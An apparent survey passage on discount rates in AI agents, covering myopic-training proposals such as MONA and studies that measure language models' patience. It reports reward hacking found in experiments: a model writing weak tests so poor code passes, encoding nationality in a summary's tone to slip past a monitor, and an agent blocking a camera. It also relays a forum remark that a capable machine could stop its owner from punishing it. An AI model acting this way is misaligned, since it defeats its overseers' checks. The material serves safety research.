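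That remedy may not work if a model understands it is in training, because the model could turn down the later coins to keep its long-term goal intact. It would then behave the same in the test as a truly short-sighted model, and the developer would learn little. The test is more informative early in training, before the model knows much about its situation.

Carlsmith also considers whether training might give a model longer-term goals because such goals would motivate it to score well. Training changes a model through many tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. He doubts, by analogy, that a tiny adjustment to a man who mainly wants to spend the coming weeks with his family could turn him into someone who plans for the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, since a very large number of small adjustments can have surprising results.

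Longer training episodes only partly weaken this case. An agent trained on month-long projects has a direct reason to care about the whole month but not about the year after. Carlsmith still suspects that such an agent would be more likely to acquire longer-term goals, because it would have more practice thinking about distant effects, but he calls some of his intuition very hazy.

Developers may also want a model to pursue goals that take longer than any practical training episode. A developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over a year can't wait a year to give each reward, so they might reward actions that look likely to raise the year's profit. The model might then learn to care about the year's profit, or only about how its actions look to whoever scores them. A model that cared about the year's profit would be more patient than the length of its training episodes suggests.

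The case for short-sightedness is strong on what training rewards and weaker on what goals models form. Krueger and colleagues experimented on learners too simple to form elaborate goals. The experiments show that some training methods give these learners no incentive to act for the sake of later episodes, but not that a capable language model trained by the same methods would be indifferent to them.

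### Building in a steep discount rate

Some people have wanted AI agents to be short-sighted. In an old online discussion, one participant proposed hard-wiring a fairly steep discount rate into any AI, arguing that agents with very low rates are extremely difficult to control through market incentives. The worry was that the most patient agents would save and invest until their values determined almost the entire future. An impatient machine would spend its earnings and have to keep earning more.

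In the saving model from the previous section, an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 spends half its wealth each year. If it starts with 100 units, earns 5% on the rest and has no other income, it has about 0.16 units left after ten years and will soon need to trade with people again. Under the same conditions, an agent with a factor of 0.99 has about 147 units and may never need to.

Another participant replied that people would soon have nothing to bargain with anyway, and that the more conventional solution is to program the machine to want what people want. On this view, the main problem is the machine's power, because a machine far more capable than people will probably get its way whatever its discount rate. The same participant thought it unwise to rely on rewards and punishments, since a very capable machine would find a way to stop its owner from punishing it.

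The proposer answered that programming a machine and letting it run is not control in the usual sense. People's wishes change, and they will want to steer machines towards things they didn't foresee. To do that, they need something that the machine values and only people can supply, even if it is just a pat on the head. The machine should discount these pats steeply, so that it doesn't annoy people today as part of a long plan to collect more pats later.

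The proposer wanted the machine to discount human welfare at a different rate, one that matched people's own. If the machine discounted their welfare faster than they did, it could threaten them with a terrible future that it hardly minded. If it discounted more slowly, it could threaten to delay what they wanted now. The other participant thought this rate didn't need to be set separately, because a machine that wants for people what they want for themselves would adopt their discount rate too.

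This exchange shows the proposal's main weakness. The plan depends on people being able to withhold what the machine wants, but impatience limits only what the machine saves, not what it can take. Impatience may even make theft more attractive. In the raid game, an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 that deals with a neighbour every day would take any stockpile worth more than about 526 days of later losses. An agent discounting at 5% a year would hold off until the stockpile was worth about 7,300 days of losses. The proposal works best where an enforcer already protects property, since the impatient agent then has to earn what it spends.

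### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

More recent work makes the training short-sighted and relies on an overseer for foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rewarding each action only for its immediate result plus the overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. The overseer judges whether the action looks like a good idea, without waiting to see how it turns out.

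Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. An agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to prepare a trick that would only raise those rewards, even if it knows how. They prove a version of this. In their model, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the current step.

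They tested the method in three settings, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model in two of them:

- **Writing tests.** The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, so that poor code could pass. With MONA the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
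- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan. In the artificial data, the right answer matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to smuggle nationality through in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never penalized it. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.
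- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid world earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push in both.

In published results that Heath re-examined, ordinary training of a neural network on the box task led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and an overseer that judged perfectly, hacking fell to 0% and the intended behaviour rose to 99.9%. To hack the task, the agent must first block the camera, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step, and only then can it get a second reward of 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes the penalty into account but not the later reward.

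Imperfect overseers make this harder. Heath replaced the perfect judge with one learned from examples, and in the best run the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agents may have avoided hacking only because they had learned to do very little. Farquhar and colleagues found a different problem when they based the overseer's approval on actual outcomes. In the loan task, they let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scored the result, and the model learned to signal nationality to the copy.

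MONA also shows why short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted behaviour. In the raid game from the first section, a short-sighted agent raids because that earns 14 now instead of 10. If an overseer with a discount factor of 0.9 adds its estimate of all later payoffs, respect scores 100 and a raid 68, just as for a patient agent, so the short-sighted agent leaves its neighbour alone. Because the patience comes from the overseer, the agent also inherits the overseer's errors. If the overseer wrongly expects the raid to go unpunished, it approves of the raid and the agent carries it out.

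Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to guarantee short-sightedness. Language models trained to predict only the next token already write coherent paragraphs, and a model that has acquired a character of its own in training might pursue longer plans that reinforcement learning never rewarded. Developers can also choose a horizon of several steps. Unlike a lower discount factor, this gives full value to rewards within the horizon and none to rewards beyond it. In the box task, a longer horizon brought back the hacking, but it also improved the agent's performance when the overseer's judgement was noisy.

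The drawback is that the agent learns only plans the overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They say the method is probably unnecessary for current systems and don't recommend using it yet. As with the agents trained not to care how long they run, the loss of performance gives developers a commercial reason to avoid the method.

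### Sessions and retirement

Deployment can add more boundaries. A session may end after a single answer, and unless the product stores a memory, the next one starts from nothing. The developer also eventually withdraws the model. An agent that cares only about its own payoffs has a reason to discount later ones if it may be replaced (see the previous section).

An announced withdrawal date changes the pattern of that discounting. An agent that expects a 5% chance of withdrawal each month gives a payoff next month a weight of 0.95 and a payoff in a year a weight of 0.54. If the developer announces that it will withdraw the model in two months, the agent becomes more patient within those two months, giving payoffs full weight, but gives later payoffs no weight.

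Retirement shortens an agent's horizon only if the agent cares about its own continuation, or about rewards it has to be there to collect. A model running a warehouse might skip a repair that would only help after the model is retired if it cares only about its own results, but it should do the repair if it wants the warehouse to run well.

A retirement date could make a patient agent look impatient. An agent with lasting goals may rush to finish its work, or to place resources where they will keep serving those goals, because it won't get another chance. Tannira and Bettencourt argue more generally that present-oriented behaviour can be a rational response to hazard, so hurry alone is poor evidence of a short time horizon.

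How long a model stays in service is also weak evidence of what it learned to care about. A model that runs for two years may have trained entirely on tasks that ended within an hour, with no reward for anything afterwards. If it learned to care only about results within each task, two years of service won't make it patient. A model with longer-term goals would still care about what happens after its retirement, even if it is retired early.

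## What language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Several research groups have measured patience in language models, mostly with a test that psychologists use on people. The researcher offers a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, repeats the offer with other amounts and delays, and estimates the discount rate that best fits the answers. Models from 2023 and 2024 mostly looked less patient than people, while several models in a 2026 study looked far more patient. Two ways of questioning the same model also gave very different rates.

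### From a choice to a value of k

A single choice puts a limit on k, the hyperbolic discount parameter. Suppose someone can have $31 today or $85 in seven days. With V = A / (1 + kD), the two offers are equally good when 31 = 85 / (1 + 7k), so

k = (85 / 31 − 1) / 7 ≈ 0.25 per day.

Anyone who takes the $31 has a k above 0.25, and anyone who waits for the $85 has a lower one. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.0004 for a choice between $47 today and $50 in 160 days. A person who waits for the $85 but takes the $47 therefore has a k between 0.0004 and 0.25.

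More questions narrow the range. The Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists often use to estimate k, has 27. If a respondent waits whenever a question's threshold is 0.0025 or more, and takes the immediate money whenever it is 0.001 or less, the usual estimate is the geometric mean of the two, about 0.0016. When no single k fits every answer, the scorer picks the k that agrees with the most answers and reports the share that agree as a measure of consistency.

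The questionnaire gave a daily discount rate of k = 0.0016 for several recent language models and k = 0.013 for a group of people. At the models' rate, $100 due in a year is worth 100 / (1 + 0.0016 × 365), or about $63 today, compared with about $17 at the people's rate.

A researcher can also search for the point at which a respondent switches between the sooner and later rewards. If someone is equally happy with $400 now and $1,000 in a year, their k is (1000 / 400 − 1) / 365, or 0.0041. A third method fits a formula to all the answers at once and allows for some random choices. The three methods would give the same k for a respondent with one stable discount rate.

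### The first measurements

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens (here a made-up currency) in one month. The later option came 1 to 36 months after the sooner one and paid interest of 5% to 200% a year, so for a three-year wait it ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens. Language models often favour whichever option is listed first, so each option was listed first half the time.

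GPT-3.5 was about as likely to wait for a later reward at 5% interest as at 200%, but its choices did depend on the amounts when both rewards came at the same time. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that GPT-3.5 compared the dates first and the amounts only when the dates were equal. No discount rate can describe such choices, because any discount rate implies that a large enough sum makes the wait worthwhile.

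GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, so Goli and Singh could fit a yearly discount rate to its answers. Allowing for the margin of error, the rate was between 172% and 221% when the model answered directly and between 121% and 147% when it reasoned step by step first. The human studies they used for comparison all found rates below 100%. When the rewards were US dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in earlier experiments on people. The direct-answer estimate is less certain than its margin of error suggests, because part of the range lies above 200%, the highest interest rate offered.

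The study also compared 22 languages. English usually requires "will" or "going to" to describe the future, while some languages, such as German, let speakers use the present tense ("Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go tomorrow to the cinema"). Earlier research had linked languages like German to more saving and long-term planning. GPT-4 followed the same pattern, with a directly elicited rate of 172% to 195% in those languages and 195% to 221% in the others.

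This is weak evidence that grammar matters. With step-by-step reasoning, the two groups' margins of error overlapped, and individual languages differed far more than the groups did. GPT-4 chose to wait 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. The ranking of the languages also changed with the model and the method. Goli and Singh had GPT translate the questions, so some of the differences could come from the translations.

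In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) used the switching-point method on nine models. They asked each model to choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years, and repeated each choice 100 times. They took the immediate sum that a model chose half the time as its value for the delayed $1,000. Before fitting k, they also tested whether this value fell steadily with delay and whether the model preferred some money to none. Only three of the nine models passed, and all three discounted more steeply than people. The other six were too inconsistent to compare with people.

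Some other models of the same period looked patient. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models a set of psychology experiments, including one on choices between sooner and later sums. It scored each model on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the average person, so the scores don't convert into k. Google's text-bison and Meta's LLaMA-2-70 looked short-sighted. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude and the chat version of LLaMA-2-70 looked far-sighted, and GPT-4 was close to human. The two LLaMA models differ only in the further training that made one of them a chat assistant, so that training changed the measured patience a great deal.

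### The Kirby questionnaire in 2026

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the 27 Kirby questions to a Gemini model, a Claude model and two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-4B, had a k of 0.0025, and the other three models had 0.0016. The human controls in Kirby's study had 0.013. At these values, $100 due in a year is worth $52 now for Qwen3-4B, $63 for the other three models and $17 for the people.

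Three models got exactly the same score, but their discount rates may still differ somewhat, because 27 two-way questions can sort respondents into at most 28 ranges of k, and fewer when questions share a threshold. At least two questions nearly do, since choosing between $20 today and $55 in a week has almost the same threshold as choosing between $31 and $85. All three models had a consistency of 93%, which means that a k of 0.0016 fitted 25 of each model's 27 answers.

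Rios-Sialer and colleagues also told the Qwen models to answer as heroin patients, whom Kirby had found to discount about twice as steeply as the controls. The instruction multiplied k by about 1.6 in both models, to 0.0041 in Qwen3-4B and 0.0025 in Qwen3-8B. This increase roughly matched the difference between Kirby's groups, but k in both models was still no more than a third of its value for Kirby's controls.

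A second method in the same study gave results that conflict with the questionnaire's. For each question, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the model switched, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions. Its median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' 0.013. By this measure it would value $100 in a year at about $13 instead of $52. Qwen3-8B switched on only eight questions, and its median k of 0.057 excludes the other 19.

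The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did worse when asked to reason first, switching on only ten questions. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, and kept choosing the $31 as the later offer rose to $620. Refusing $620 implies a k above 2.7, about a thousand times its questionnaire score. At $85 it mentioned "potential inflation" as a reason to take the money now, but prices would have had to nearly triple within a week to justify that.

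Qwen3-8B became more willing to wait when it reasoned as a heroin patient. It chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote that waiting might help its recovery. It also waited 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, which no positive discount rate can explain. In other cases the reasoning had little to do with the answer. With the heroin persona, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days and gave reasons to take the money now. When the later reward was $925, it gave nearly the same reasons and then chose to wait.

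Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a different problem with the same small model. They varied the delay and the premium (the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one) and fitted the model's probability of waiting as a function of both. They used the fit to estimate the premium at which the model was equally likely to wait or not.

For any agent that discounts, this premium should rise with the delay. If the sooner sum is available now, the premium is k times the delay, so at k = 0.0016 it is 4.8% for 30 days and 58% for a year. Qwen3-4B's premium fell as the delay grew, so it accepted less compensation for waiting longer. Qwen3-8B's premium rose with the delay, as expected, though the model discounted little over short delays. The questionnaire had still given Qwen3-4B a k of 0.0025 and a consistency of 89%. Its scoring finds a best-fitting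 k for any set of answers, even if the respondent doesn't discount in the ordinary sense.

The conflict between the two studies may arise partly because Tak and colleagues let the model reason before answering, while the questionnaire scores come from direct answers. They also tested whether models meet basic conditions of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models that answered without reasoning often failed, and Tak and colleagues conclude that these models' economic choices can't be treated as expressions of stable preferences. If so, the low k values for Qwen in the questionnaire don't measure a preference.

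### Savings advice, waiting time and games

Three other 2026 studies measured something close to patience without asking models to choose between two dated sums for themselves.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied the advice GPT-5.2 gives people on spending, saving and investing. They asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for such advice. They then simulated people who followed the model's advice every year of their adult lives, with realistic wages, job losses and investment returns, using a second model to convert the written advice into amounts. A standard economic model of lifetime saving matches the resulting behaviour only with an unusually high discount factor, which means the advice is unusually patient. The main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

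However, anything that makes people save more raises the estimated discount factor, including rules of thumb. GPT-5.2 often recommended round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and it advised retired people to spend their savings too slowly. Suppose a retired person has 20 years to live and no other income, and that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility. With no time preference, they should spend 5% of their wealth this year. If an adviser recommends 4%, the discount factor that fits is about 1.02, as if the retired person cared more about later years than about this one. But the adviser may have just repeated a common rule. GPT-5.2 relied less on such rules when Choukhmane and colleagues wrote a more structured request that mentioned lifetime planning.

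In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user from a given country should accept a payment, from $1 to $25, for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They did this for 193 countries and estimated the payment at which each model switched from no to yes. Averaged over the models, it was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. The models differed more than the two regions did. For African users, the average was $1.10 for GLM-5.2 and $13.10 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the question also affected the results. In one of the three versions, Mistral Large 3 gave every country the maximum of $25.

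These payments are prices for an hour of someone's time, so they can't be used to calculate a discount rate. A discount rate describes how a payoff's value falls when it arrives later, whereas a delayed patient loses an hour they could have spent on something else. The models' answers fit this interpretation. For two models, a country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation in their answers between countries, while a patience score from surveys in each country explained less than 30% for every model.

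In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to infer a discount factor from how models played games. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played games of one to five rounds with a partner that followed a known rule. In one game, both players drew on a shared stock that could run out. Suppose taking more gives a player 3 extra tokens now but 4 fewer in the next round. A player trying only to maximize its own tokens should take more if its discount factor is below 0.75.

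But a player that doesn't think about the next round would do the same, and so would one that prefers to repeat its last move. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the discount factor together with the chance that a model looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat itself and its concern for the partner, for inequality and for the environment. They also made an assumption that favours patience. Before seeing any play, they gave a 94% chance that the discount factor is above 0.5, with an average of 0.8. If only a few choices were informative, an estimate of high patience would partly reflect that assumption.

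The discount factor in these games also applies to rounds of a single conversation, so it is weak evidence of how a model would treat a payoff a year away. A more useful finding for this question is that all three models gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in questionnaires about sharing money, but almost none in the games. The questionnaires didn't cover time, but if models' answers about generosity are a poor guide to how they play, their answers about patience may be too.

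The table sets the measurements side by side.

| Study | Models | Questions | Fitted quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 1,000 tokens in a month, or more 1 to 36 months later | Yearly discount rate | No rate fits GPT-3.5; GPT-4 at 172–221%, or 121–147% after reasoning |
| Ross and colleagues | Three that passed a test, of nine | Up to $1,000 now, or $1,000 in 1 month to 50 years | k | All three higher than people |
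| Coda-Forno and colleagues | 35 models | Sooner or later sums | Score relative to the average person | Wide spread; GPT-4 close to people |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | 27 Kirby questions | k per day | 0.0016–0.0025; people 0.013 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, search | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | The same immediate sums and delays, with the later sum varied | Median k per day | 0.018 and 0.057 |
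| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | Sooner or later sums | Premium needed at each delay | Falls with delay for 4B, rises for 8B |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Requests for financial advice | Discount factor in a lifetime saving model | Unusually high |
| He and colleagues | Five models | Payment for a one-hour delay | Payment accepted | $7.50 (Africa) to $12.20 (Europe) |
| Abels and colleagues | Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 | Three games of up to five rounds | Discount factor per round, with other traits | Questionnaires showed more generosity than play |

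### Why the findings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the models with different groups of people. Kirby's controls, with a k of 0.013, would value $100 in a year at $17, a yearly rate of about 475%. The people in Goli and Singh's comparison studies had rates below 100%. Two of those studies, both Danish, found rates of 25% and 28%, which make $100 in a year worth about $80. GPT-4 values it at $31 to $37, so it looks patient compared with Kirby's controls but impatient compared with the Danes. The Gemini and Claude models that look extremely patient compared with Kirby's controls value it at $63, so they would also look impatient compared with the Danes.

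The human figures differ partly because people were asked different questions. The Kirby items quoted above concern sums under $100 and delays from a week to a few months, so applying k = 0.013 to a full year extrapolates beyond those delays. People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones, as Thaler's subjects did with $15 and $3,000. A claim that a model is "more patient than people" therefore needs to specify which people and which questions.

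For agents that deal with each other every day, differences between these rates matter mainly when there is a large stockpile to steal. At 200% a year, roughly GPT-4's rate, an agent would refrain from a raid if the gain were worth less than about 330 days of the losses it would suffer afterward. At 5%, the threshold would be roughly twenty years of losses.

Newer models might also be more patient, which would fit Gabaix and Laibson's account, in which better forecasters look more patient even if their preferences are the same. But the questions changed too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between tokens over periods of up to three years, while the 2026 models answered 27 questions about dollars. Separating the two effects would require asking old and new models the same questions. The spread of answers within one generation in *CogBench* also shows that a model's release date predicts its answers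 poorly.

Memorisation is another possible cause. Kirby's questionnaire dates from the 1990s, and the text that models learn from probably includes its questions, its scoring and many discussions of the right answer. A model could then give patient answers to familiar questions and erratic ones to new amounts. The Qwen results fit this explanation, with high consistency on the original items and wild values when the later sum changed, but they would also fit a model with no stable preference. A direct test would change the amounts and delays but keep the thresholds. For example, $40 today or $130 in nine days has a threshold of 0.25, almost the same as $31 today or $85 in a week. A model with a real k would treat the two questions alike.

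Even fresh questions can test a model's arithmetic instead of its preferences. An impatient person who can save and borrow at 5% a year should still wait whenever waiting earns more than that. At a delay of one year, that person's measured k would be about 0.00014, less than a tenth of the 0.0016 found for Gemini and Claude. A model would get a similar score if it calculated the interest and compared it with a bank's rate, or if it just picked the larger number. Neither result would show how the model weighs its own future against its present.

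Faulty arithmetic can also make a model less patient. Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4's discount rate by roughly a third but led Qwen3-4B to turn down twenty times as much money for waiting a week. The reasoning seems to have changed how each model handled the question. If each model had a fixed time preference, at least one of its two answers, with or without reasoning, measured it poorly.

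The money is also hypothetical. Many experiments on people use hypothetical sums, but a person can at least imagine spending $85 next week. A model whose conversation ends after its answer has no use for the money on either date. GPT sometimes responded that an AI has no preferences, so Goli and Singh told it to assume that it was a paid survey participant and inserted a line in which it had already agreed. The discount rates they measured may therefore describe the simulated participant. The heroin persona also suggests this, since a short instruction changed k by a factor of 1.6.

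Finally, a model that gives patient advice might not be patient with its own resources. Ordinary financial advice favours saving, and a model that has learned from it will sound patient when someone asks what to do with their wages. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices about risk and loss changed when it advised a teenager or a pensioner instead of playing one, but they didn't repeat the comparison for time. GPT-5.2's patient advice is therefore better evidence of how a model would manage a client's savings than of whether it would spend or keep its own.

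## The case that an agent's patience comes from its prompt and its principal

A language model may have no discount rate of its own. On this view, its patience depends on the role it plays, the wording of the question, the instructions in its prompt and the interests of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Similarly, a lawyer may hurry one client's case and drag out another's without the lawyer's own patience changing, because the clients want different things.

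### Deadlines and the order of options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 versions of an investment choice. Each version offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Nine in ten versions also set a deadline, from one month to 50 years away, by which the result had to count. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so an agent should take it whatever its discount rate. The study's main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time with these deadlines.

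The model's choices depended almost entirely on which option came first, and hardly at all on the size of the later sum, so it was not guessing, though it appears to be. In 95% to 100% of cases, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few other large models took the option that could pay in time. The table shows how often some of the models chose the ten-year option.

| Model | No deadline, $20,000 first | No deadline, larger sum first | Two-year deadline |
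|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 0–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 0–3% |

Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 62% of the time, but it nearly always took whichever option was listed second, so this rate is little evidence of how it values time. Claude Opus 4.7 almost always waited when the prompt gave no deadline and never did when the prompt gave a two-year deadline. That supports the view that the prompt sets the horizon, although a patient agent would also take the earlier sum for a client who needed the money within two years.

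Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models succeed by a rule of thumb, taking the early money whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. But the later sum always arrived after exactly ten years, so the rule gives the same answers as working out which sum would arrive in time. If the later sum arrived after seven years and the deadline were eight years away, the rule would wrongly favour the early $20,000. The smaller Claude models went back to choosing by position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away and both sums could arrive in time, which is some evidence that they weren't reasoning about the dates.

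### Instructions and personas

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how far an instruction can shift a model's patience. They gave 12 models lists of choices between a few cents soon and slightly more some weeks later, and asked for the first question at which the model would wait. They used the answer to estimate a discount factor for the delay, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. They then told each model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the two estimates, which could differ by at most 0.33.

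Only two models came close to that maximum, DeepSeek-reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Grok-3-mini from Elon Musk's xAI. Both reason before answering. They also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. GPT-4o became less patient even when the prompt asked it to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer under every prompt, and no model's answers changed systematically when the prompt placed it in Iran, Europe or the United States.

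These results support the prompt view only for models that can follow the instruction. The scale also has a low ceiling. With a four-week delay, as in one of the study's examples, an agent that discounts at 5% a year and one that discounts at 60% would both score 0.95. A model that never changes its answer might therefore be very patient or repeating a stock reply.

Personas had large effects in an experiment modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one sweet now or wait for two. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran 19,200 agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent could eat the marshmallow in any of 20 simulated minutes for a reward of 1, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. About 76% waited until the end.

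The researchers estimated how each condition changed the odds that an agent would eat in any given minute:

- **Age.** The odds were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 7.6 times as high for one playing an old person.
- **Craving.** An agent that merely liked sweets had 0.28 times the odds of one that craved them.
- **Company.** An agent that couldn't see what others did had 0.78 times the odds of one that could.
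- **Self-questioning.** Requiring the agent to ask itself questions before acting, instead of leaving this optional, raised the odds by 42%.

Suppose an adult agent has a 0.1% chance of eating in each minute, and so a 2% chance of giving in over 20 minutes. The effect of age multiplies the odds by 66, which raises the chance to about 6% a minute, or 72% over the whole test. Company had a much smaller effect in practice, since 76.3% of isolated agents waited to the end and 75.4% of the others did.

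Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit any discount rate. An agent with a fixed discount factor should wait if that factor is at least 0.966 per minute, because 0.966^20 is about 0.5. If waiting is worthwhile at the start, it becomes more worthwhile as the reward gets closer, and this is also true for hyperbolic discounters. Yet about half of the agents that ate the marshmallow had first chosen to wait. They may have been acting out a character whose resolve weakens, or reacting to others who gave in.

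Developers can also change a model's patience without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct (the numbers it computes as it runs) that separates long-term from short-term answers. Steering the model, by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations, multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. In open-ended answers, steering one way produced advice about urgent problems, and steering the other way produced advice about strategy. Slightly stronger steering made the text worse, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

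### Patience as a setting in bargaining

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu 2026) gives the clearest reason to separate an agent's patience from its principal's. In its experiments, one language model sells goods to another. They take turns proposing a quantity and a price for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The prompt gives each agent both sides' discount factors per round.

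In theory, the more patient side should get more. Suppose both sides know everything and can bargain for as long as they like. The side making an offer gives the other just enough to match what it could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. If the buyer makes the first offer, its share of the total gain, or surplus, is

(1 − δ of seller) / (1 − δ of seller × δ of buyer).

If the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, the buyer gets 0.1 / 0.64, or about 16%, of the surplus when it makes the first offer. If the seller makes the first offer, the buyer gets about 6%.

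Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental conditions could explain in how agents split the surplus. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers with a discount factor of 0.4 got 40% of the surplus from sellers with a factor of 0.9. When the factors were reversed, buyers got 71%.

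In ordinary bargaining, a discount factor describes how much delay costs the bargainer. When an AI agent bargains, a round takes seconds, and the principal's real costs come from delays such as late deliveries and waiting for staff to approve the deal. A factor of 0.9 per half-minute round corresponds to a discount rate of about 11 million per cent a year, which no principal has. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish strategic patience, the factor that the principal can choose for the prompt, from economic patience, the principal's real cost of delay, which it cannot choose.

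Liang and Xu tested whether a principal with a discount factor of 0.9 per round should tell its agent the true figure. For sellers, 0.9 was the best setting on average for all nine models. For buyers, five of the nine models earned more when the prompt gave a lower factor. GPT-4o-mini gained 278, compared with an average total surplus of roughly 1,560 per contract. When the principal's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers with a prompt that exaggerated the principal's patience. Some of these gains may be luck, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, though their tests confirm that the setting affects profit. They also always told each side the other's factor, so the results may not hold when patience is private.

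### A steadier horizon behind the answers

Those who think agents have their own patience can reply that it shows in long-running work. A coding agent that spends an hour on tests that will save three hours next month acts as if an hour next month is worth at least a third of an hour now. If it made similar trade-offs across many projects and prompts, it would have a stable time preference in practice, even if it chose $31 today over $85 next week in a survey.

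The same experiments offer some support for this. Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose the ten-year option in either order. GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time when the later sum was $100,000 and always when it was larger. This resembles an agent that discounts at about 17% a year, with some noise in its choices. In the marshmallow test, nearly all agents waited once Manakina and colleagues removed the age and craving personas, so the personas may have overridden a default willingness to wait.

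Liang and Xu's agents also followed their stated patience only in part. Buyers with a discount factor of 0.4 got 40% of the surplus from sellers with a factor of 0.9. By the formula above, averaged over who makes the first offer, a buyer would need a factor of about 0.85 to get that much. When the prompts left out discounting, the agents reached deals just as efficient as when both sides had a factor of 0.9, but took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4. The ranking of OpenAI's, Google's and Alibaba's models by the buyers' share of the surplus also stayed the same. Some bargaining habits therefore seem to come from training.

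But these habits may not reflect patience. A model that tends toward even splits would also give an impatient buyer 40%. And waiting 20 simulated minutes for twice the reward shows little about how an agent would treat a payoff a year away. The reply requires studies that follow agents through weeks of real work, and none of these did.

### Inferring patience from behaviour

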